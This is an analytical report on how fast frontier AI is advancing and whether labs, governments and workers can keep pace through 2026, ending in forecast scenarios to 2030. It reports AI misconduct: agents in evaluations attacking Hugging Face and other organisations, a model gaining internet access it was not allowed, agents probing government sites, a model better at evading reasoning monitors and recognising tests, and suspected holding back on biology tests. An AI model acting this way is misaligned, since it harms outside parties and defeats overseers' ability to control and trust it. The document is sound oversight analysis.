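OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days, and that one person testing o3 had less than a week. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

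METR got access to o3 about three weeks before its release and to GPT-5 about four weeks before. These periods aren't directly comparable with the six months before GPT-4's release, which included training the model to behave better. Still, testing clearly got shorter between 2023 and 2025. Companies have published too few comparable figures since then to show whether the trend continued.

Thorough outside reviews now take longer than the gap between models. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted about eleven weeks, and the company finished training two more models in that time. One solution is to have evaluators work inside the company all the time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who follow models during training and can speak directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion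 in this over five years. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or 0.5% of the rate at which it was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. But Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

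### Tests that tell less

More time for testing helps only if safe and unsafe models get different results. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and a test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A model that passes then has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, a model with the same passing result has a 6.6% chance of being unsafe, almost three times as high.

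OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi quotes at length, describes changes of this kind. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same on most alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Zvi takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. They could also mean that the model's behaviour hasn't changed, and the scores alone don't show which is true.

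Tests of dangerous knowledge also gave conflicting results. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio, another evaluator, found that the model was better on some tests and worse on others. Zvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the conflict.

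Evidence about a model can also arrive too late to guide its release. METR agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it would probably have disagreed with only the report to rely on. Its confidence came partly from evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular risk reports.

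The case for the change is that if one company stops alone, less careful companies may determine how fast AI develops while the overall danger stays the same. But a commitment to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. If seven weeks doesn't count as a significant lead, the new condition would rarely have required any company to pause since early 2024.

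Transformer's headline about the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was premature, since Anthropic delayed a major training run nine months later. But that delay was voluntary, and without a binding rule, outsiders have little basis for objecting if the company chooses differently next time.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the attack did little tangible damage, but that more capable systems could do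 far more if they behaved similarly.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which it trains models, for several weeks.

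OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The next serious incident came on 20 September, 23 days after that run was cleared to start, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. On 25 September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* says that agents found keys to data at the Department of Education but collected only public information.

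Hours later, OpenAI paused work with its most capable models, including training, evaluation and any use that involved tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, six days later, after the company tightened its security and blocked internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

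After the pause, it was still unclear whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room, which lets staff monitor the computing jobs its models run and stop them quickly. OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November.

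On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The table lists the main stops and delays.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Start date not public |
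| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 6 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled for October |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date |

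### Calls to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that Hugging Face had been attacked. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and international agreements that include China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own.

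His rivals mostly responded with statements rather than action. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the pace and promised to host embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed its own model over safety and security concerns. None of them committed to slower progress.

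Some employees want more than that. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some staff think the problems can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Some also fear that executives will put commercial interests first. OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and most of the year's incidents did happen during internal training or testing. Mills's sources know models that outsiders can't examine, but people who are worried are probably more likely to talk to a reporter.

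OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific mechanism in November. Companies would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

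Loss also does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the stage that helped produce the acceleration of 2024. A company could stay within an agreed loss limit and still make its models much better at programming or hacking. The exchange is a modest advance because the two companies now publish comparable data that they used to keep secret, but it has not produced an agreement.

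In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he still rejects a full stop to AI development. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are too large to give up, and companies can build it safely. He also expects good practices to spread as companies compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then often take more interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

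### Using AI to make AI safe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety work as AI improves. Once AI can do much of AI research, a company could move many of its AI workers from building stronger models to checking and controlling them, so that each generation would help make the next one safe. That would shorten the nine weeks in the example above, possibly by enough to keep up with faster releases.

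Cotra thinks the basic idea is sound because much safety research resembles the machine-learning research at which AI is already useful, and safety researchers she knows report large gains. Security work gives some further support. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of AI-driven searches across the industry.

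Her first doubt is whether there will be enough time. The plan needs a period, preferably of six months or more, in which AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. She expects crunch time to last only about twelve months, and companies could spend much of that deciding what to do. AI might also become excellent at improving AI before it is much use for anything else, in which case a company would have warning but little help from AI.

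Trust is another difficulty, because an AI with aims of its own would have reason to do safety work badly. Staff could check everything it produced, but that would be slow. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers each produce one result a week, and 100 people can each check ten a week. Nine in ten results go unchecked. The company must either use only the checked results and lose most of the benefit, or use them all and trust systems it doesn't yet know to be safe.

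Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that companies don't carry it out. None has said what share of its AI labour it would move to safety, and each would be under great pressure to stay ahead of its rivals. She imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable AI workers that assigns only 100 of them to safety. That may be more than the number of people who worked on safety before, but the other 99.9% of the AI workers would be speeding up AI progress.

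A law could require companies to spend half their computing power on safety, but regulators would need great technical skill to decide what counts as safety work. An agreement between companies might break competition law. Cotra would rather see companies raise the share gradually and publish it, since large organisations are bad at changing direction suddenly. She would also like the transition from automated research to vastly superhuman AI to take ten years or more instead of one.

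Anthropic is now trying a very small version of this redirection. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic may use the model for safety and security work during that time if it judges the model safe for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

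If a new frontier model arrives every 60 days, a company that waits 14 days before using each one for capability research would be without the newest model less than a quarter of the time. With a 60-day wait, it would always be doing that research with models at least one generation old.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. One wait per generation would then add at most 84 days, and less in practice, because older models can continue capability research in the meantime. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. His criticism is fair if the rule stays as it is, but Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and says it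 may lengthen the wait.

### Control or strain

The best evidence that laboratories can slow down is Anthropic's delay in November. Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted it, whereas OpenAI paused training after incidents. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays costly, and they came around the time of the company's stock-market debut. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

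Investors didn't punish the company for the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. But they may have risen for another reason. According to Mynavi News, investors also noticed Amodei's remark that Claude was speeding up the development of in-house software, and shares in several software companies fell.

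The same facts also suggest that the laboratories had fallen behind. A company that needs to reassign more than 100 people and fix 18,000 security issues before its next training run probably had too few people doing that work. OpenAI had another incident within a month of ending its first pause, and Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the company expects to need more pauses.

The stops are also small compared with the acceleration. If all progress stopped for six weeks in a year, Anthropic's pace would fall only from METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.7 times. Returning to the old rate would take about 25 weeks without progress each year. The actual delay set progress back by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects continued. Amodei nevertheless considers six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

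Laboratories can evidently stop particular work for days or weeks, even when this sets them back somewhat, but none has shown that it can keep to a slower pace for months while rivals continue. Staff transfers and embedded evaluators could relieve the pressure for longer than a pause, because they add to the safety work a company can do on every later model. Anthropic says it will postpone pretraining again in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. A second delay would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first, especially if a competitor had taken the lead by then.

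## Judging the pressure on governments, firms and workers

A laboratory can stop a training run within hours, but a legislature usually takes a year or more to pass a law, and a worker may need three or four years to train for a new occupation. These periods barely shrink when AI improves faster, so AI changes more during each of them.

A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed within two years lapses. In autumn 2026, the best model succeeded half the time on tasks of about one work week. If Congress spent two years writing a law with that model in mind, AI would by then be able to do tasks of about 11 work weeks at the same success rate, with task length doubling every seven months, or 64 work weeks with it doubling every four. At the faster rate, Congress would have to finish in under 14 months to keep the growth to 11-fold.

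Steady progress is enough to cause this strain. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will again grow 11-fold during the two years the next law takes, this time from 11 weeks of work to more than two years. A rule that assumes a person reviews each week's worth of work may not suit a system that completes what would take that person two years. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by choosing duties that don't depend on AI's current abilities, such as reporting serious incidents, or by letting an agency update the technical details.

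### Where laws and accords stand in December 2026

The last column of the table shows how much time horizons would grow between early December 2026 and each date if they doubled every four months.

| Measure | Status | Next date | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Agreed in outline | Leaders meet in mid-December 2026 | Almost none |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, registration open | 1 January 2027 | 1.2-fold |
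| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Standards due 31 January 2027 | 1.4-fold |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed, in effect from the start of 2027 | Audits, reportedly from 2028 | At least 9-fold |
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 8-fold and 32-fold |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment took effect on 27 July and moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The first will now apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The amendment took only about eight months, so when their members agree, legislatures can move much faster than in the two-year example. The amendment also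 bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

New York's law targets developers of the strongest models. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must register with the state, publish a safety framework, and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be valuable because most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during internal training or testing.

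The compute threshold will soon be outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in two years a developer could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that now takes 10²⁶, and the law would not cover the new model. The revenue threshold could also miss dangerous models, since a small company could build one before it earns much.

The reporting deadlines should last better. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. If the clock for the Hugging Face attack started on 20 July, when OpenAI first blamed its own agents, New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July and California's by 4 August. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With annual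 revenue of $70 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Illinois imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits. An audit requirement may stay useful longer than a fixed technical test, because auditors can examine whatever models exist at the time.

The White House accord has moved faster than any of these laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed in September. On 3 December, officials and companies set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place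 by 31 January. The January deadline is four months after the signing, which is about how long AI time horizons take to double. But the companies write the standards themselves, and the government can't penalise a company that misses a deadline.

Talks between the United States and China have also moved quickly but have produced few concrete results so far. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the new dialogue would meet by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

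Donald Trump opposed global AI rules when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" a day later but gave no details or dates, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

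Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but changed his position within two months. He may struggle to deliver on the new one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this leaves him less room to keep his promises to Xi. The US government also tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips in the week of the summit.

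### Forethought's argument about compressed decisions

AI may also speed up other technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade. Governments would have to deal in quick succession with new weapons, property claims in space and the rights of digital beings, and some of their choices would be hard to reverse.

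Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Forethought estimates that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the compute for running models grows 2.5-fold each year and the models use it ten times as efficiently. If human effort grows 4% a year and AI effort grows 25-fold, AI supplies less than 0.2% of the total two years before its contribution matches that of people. From that point, total research effort grows by 8% in the first year, doubles in the second and grows 13-fold in the third. A government that watched only the total would get very little warning of the surge.

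To show what this would mean for decisions, the paper compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

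If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, but people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times faster. Forethought compares the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Suppose a government can consider two major questions at a time and needs six months for each. It can settle four a year. If 40 arise in a year, it can give each one about 18 days or leave most undecided.

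The paper accepts that AI advisers could help governments decide faster. But some decisions will come before AI is capable or trustworthy enough to help much, and others have to be made early for political reasons. A country or company that already has decisive power has little reason to agree to share it, so agreements to share power are more realistic before anyone has it. The paper therefore recommends starting work on institutions and decision-making tools now.

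The weakest part of the argument is the step from research effort to technology that people use. More researchers can't make a clinical trial finish ten times sooner, and the paper predicts slower progress in fields that depend on slow experiments. The 25-fold rate also assumes steady growth in compute, which investors may not be able to fund after about 2028. But even a speed-up much smaller than tenfold would put pressure on governments. If the number of major questions only doubled, the government in the example would have three months for each instead of six.

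### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that research determines how fast society changes. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform society, but people and institutions usually need decades to learn to use them well.

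A review on the legal site Jotwell uses an example from law to distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Training a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. If these stages took one, two and twelve years, making invention instantaneous would shorten the process only from 15 years to 14.

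Several things slow the later stages. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, Narayanan points out that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A hospital or bank also needs evidence that a system is safe before relying on it, and collecting that evidence takes time however capable the model is.

Organisations must then change how they work. The essay gives the example of electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

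Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. So AI can be very good at part of a job without replacing the people who do it. However, those tools mostly did narrow tasks, and a more general system might take over more of the job.

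Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can help with its own adoption. AI agents can write the software that connects them to a company's existing systems and use many of the same programs as its staff, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes the passage in which they reject the idea of AI as an agent that shapes its own future. The history of electricity is a good guide if AI remains a tool that people must fit into their work, but it applies less the more of that fitting AI can do itself. Even then, legal responsibility, customers' trust and the need to prove safety would slow adoption.

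These obstacles are also much weaker inside AI companies. Their staff understand a new model's faults and can use it before anyone else, without waiting for a product. AI research could therefore speed up rapidly even if AI spreads slowly elsewhere.

### What the adoption figures show

Data from American companies mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports repeated Census surveys in which the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows fourfold in that time. If adoption follows an S-curve at the surveyed pace, half of firms will use AI around the end of 2029.

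The effect on profits has spread even more slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on earnings, the same share as a year earlier. Yet among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Many firms are evidently using more AI without yet seeing an effect on earnings.

However, both the Census and McKinsey figures count a firm where one employee drafts emails with AI the same as one where AI writes most of the code. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown at least threefold a year. If spending on AI triples while the number of firms using it rises by about a third, average spending per firm more than doubles. This estimate is rough because some revenue comes from consumers and other countries, but use within firms is probably growing faster than the number of firms using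 AI.

The share of companies reporting an effect of AI on earnings, 37%, also wouldn't rise if the effect grew at those same companies. And if competitors all cut their costs with AI, they may have to lower their prices, which would benefit customers but hardly change profits. The flat 37% is therefore better evidence against a sudden economic transformation than against a growing effect in some industries.

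Evidence about AI's effect on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. An earlier version, from August 2025, put a similar gap at 13%. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, 2025) found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole.

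Both findings can be true. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 1% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them lowers total employment by less than 0.2%, which would hardly show in national statistics. Firms can also stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic may have cut back most on the same kinds of jobs, and managers may hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, even if it doesn't yet do the work.

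This uncertainty itself puts pressure on young workers. Someone who starts a three-year degree has to guess what employers will want when it ends. If AI time horizons double every seven months, they will grow about 35-fold during the degree. The adoption data suggest that the job market will change far less, but a student can't easily tell which occupations will be exceptions.

### Pressure without adoption

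A firm that has never used AI still has to repair its software when someone else's AI finds a flaw in it. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. A bank whose staff can test 100 fixes a month would have finished the 2025 batch of about 60 within the month, but would need a year for the 2026 batch.

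The bank can leave the flaws open in the meantime or install fixes it hasn't fully tested. The head of technology at one security company told Reuters that emergency fixes now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and that this causes failures.

It is less clear that such fixes caused the outages that hit American banks, airlines and offices in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal reprint, attributes them to fixes for flaws that AI had found. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials had publicly tied only one outage to such a flaw, in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The jump in fixes is therefore firmer evidence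 of pressure than the outages.

Most flaws never lead to an attack. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. At that rate only about 16 of Microsoft's 1,200 would be used, but defenders don't know in advance which ones. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. She may be right in the long run, since companies can gradually fix the flaws in old code, but until then a limited number of people have to do the work.

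The US government is short of those people. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, according to Mother Jones. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about 400 candidates are going through hiring or security checks and that the agency plans to hire at least 600 more. Even if all of them join, they will only roughly replace the staff it lost.

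The threat of cyber attack rises directly with AI capability because one group with a strong model can threaten everyone who runs vulnerable software. If an AI broke a common encryption method, every organisation that relied on it would have to replace it at once, though US officials said in December that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. One country's advance in military AI can also force others to respond before they have adopted any themselves.

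Jobs, wages and profits change mainly after firms adopt AI, though hiring can change earlier if managers act on what they expect AI to do. Local disputes over data centres follow investment. KJZZ reports that in the midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres, long before most firms had started using AI.

How much a law's delay matters therefore depends on which kind of pressure the law addresses. The EU's postponed duties mostly concern how organisations use AI. If European firms adopt AI at the American pace, the share using it might rise from 22% to about 30% during a 16-month delay. Over the same period, time horizons that double every four months would grow 16-fold, so delaying rules on security or incident reporting for as long would leave the law much further behind.

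## Making a forecast to 2030 and keeping it up to date

A law that takes two years to pass may need only small corrections by the time it takes effect, or it may be useless, depending on how fast AI advances in the meantime. A single forecast date for powerful AI doesn't show how much that pace could vary. If a forecast instead describes several paths and gives each a probability, people can prepare for more than one outcome and decide in advance which evidence should change their minds.

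### Four paths to the end of 2029

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI in September 2026, and the best public score has been rising by about 15 points a year. The table shows four possible paths over the 3.25 years from the end of that month to the end of 2029, with total progress expressed in years at today's pace.

| Path | Total progress | Score, end of 2027 | Score, end of 2028 | Score, end of 2029 | Illustrative weight |
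|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved: the pace drops by half | 1.6 years | 176 | 184 | 191 | 20% |
| Constant: the pace stays the same | 3.25 years | 186 | 201 | 216 | 35% |
| Doubled: the pace doubles at once, then holds | 6.5 years | 205 | 235 | 265 | 30% |
| Compounding: the pace doubles every year | 12.3 years | 197 | 248 | 351 | 15% |

On the compounding path, the pace after t years is 2^t times today's, so total progress is (2^t − 1)/ln 2 years.

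The weights are illustrative and reflect a judgement about the evidence up to December 2026. A reasonable person could move ten percentage points or more from one path to another. The weighted average of the four paths is about 5.3 years of progress, which matches none of them. More than a third of that average comes from the compounding path, although its weight is 15%.

Progress would be fast even on the halved path. Epoch's rule of thumb is that five ECI points equal one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, horizons on the halved path would double every eight months and grow from one work week to about seven months of work by the end of 2029. On the constant path, they would reach about 17 years. On the other two paths, the conversion gives thousands of years or more, at which point task length is no longer a useful measure.

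Early scores can be misleading because the doubled path stays ahead of the compounding one until summer 2028, so a judge has to check both the latest score and whether the pace is still rising. Progress could also switch paths. If the pace were double today's until the end of 2028 and then fell to half of today's because investment dried up, there would have been five years of progress by the end of 2029, but the pace would be slow.

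### What should change the weights

The constant path has the largest weight because the best public score has followed a nearly straight line since September 2024, and OpenAI's internal index has risen at about the same rate. But a steady score is weaker evidence than it used to be, because an index built from nearly saturated tests can hardly register even a large gain in ability. Rodriguez reports that METR has observed little speedup in AI's mathematics scores, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Zvi's *AI #196* mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge.

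The case for the doubled path comes mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's own index sped up from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). If Anthropic took a lasting lead in public models and kept up that pace, the public index would move onto the doubled path even if no other company had sped up. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in its stock-market filing that it has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on its current pace and what it expects of its next models.

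The estimate depends on the method, however. 凤凰网 reports that METR got factors from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Toby Ord argues that Mythos's unusually large training run brought a one-off gain, and that the factor is about 1.4 without it. That would be 21 points a year, between the constant and doubled paths. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Tadepalli used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals. He expected the check to cast doubt on METR's result, but it convinced him that the result was right.

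The compounding path requires AI's help with research to keep growing fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. METR's figures imply a loop strength of only about 0.4, but METR can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, which is steeper than the compounding path in the table. Evidence that Anthropic's pace rose again in 2027 without faster growth in staff or compute would justify giving the compounding path much more weight.

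The halved path could happen if investors stopped funding growth in compute, or if companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Neither is likely to halve the average pace unless it starts well before 2029. A second postponement by Anthropic, matched by its rivals, would raise the probability of this path more than another short pause by one company would.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to revise each path's weight. Suppose the best public score rises at 25 points a year or more in the first half of 2027, and the chance of this is 2% on the halved path, 10% on the constant path, 70% on the doubled path and 45% on the compounding path. Multiplying each path's weight by its chance and rescaling the results to total 100% gives new weights of about 1%, 11%, 66% and 21%. The compounding path gains little because its pace in early 2027 would not yet be very high. Its weight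 should rise sharply only if the pace keeps increasing through 2028.

### From a path to a milestone

To turn the paths into a probability of reaching a milestone by 2030, a forecaster also has to estimate how far away the milestone is. Suppose AI that can do all AI research is five years away at today's pace of progress. It would arrive in late 2028 on the compounding path and in spring 2029 on the doubled path, but not by 2030 on the other two. The weights then give a 45% chance. If the milestone is three years away at today's pace, the chance is 80%, and if it is eight years away, the chance is 15%.

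The distance to fully automated research therefore matters more than fine adjustments to the weights, and it is harder to estimate because nobody knows what ECI score full automation would correspond to. By the end of 2027, the doubled path gives only 2.5 years of progress and the compounding path gives two. Someone who expects automated research in 2027 must believe either that it is already that close or that progress will accelerate more sharply than on any of the four paths.

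### What forecasters expect, and of what

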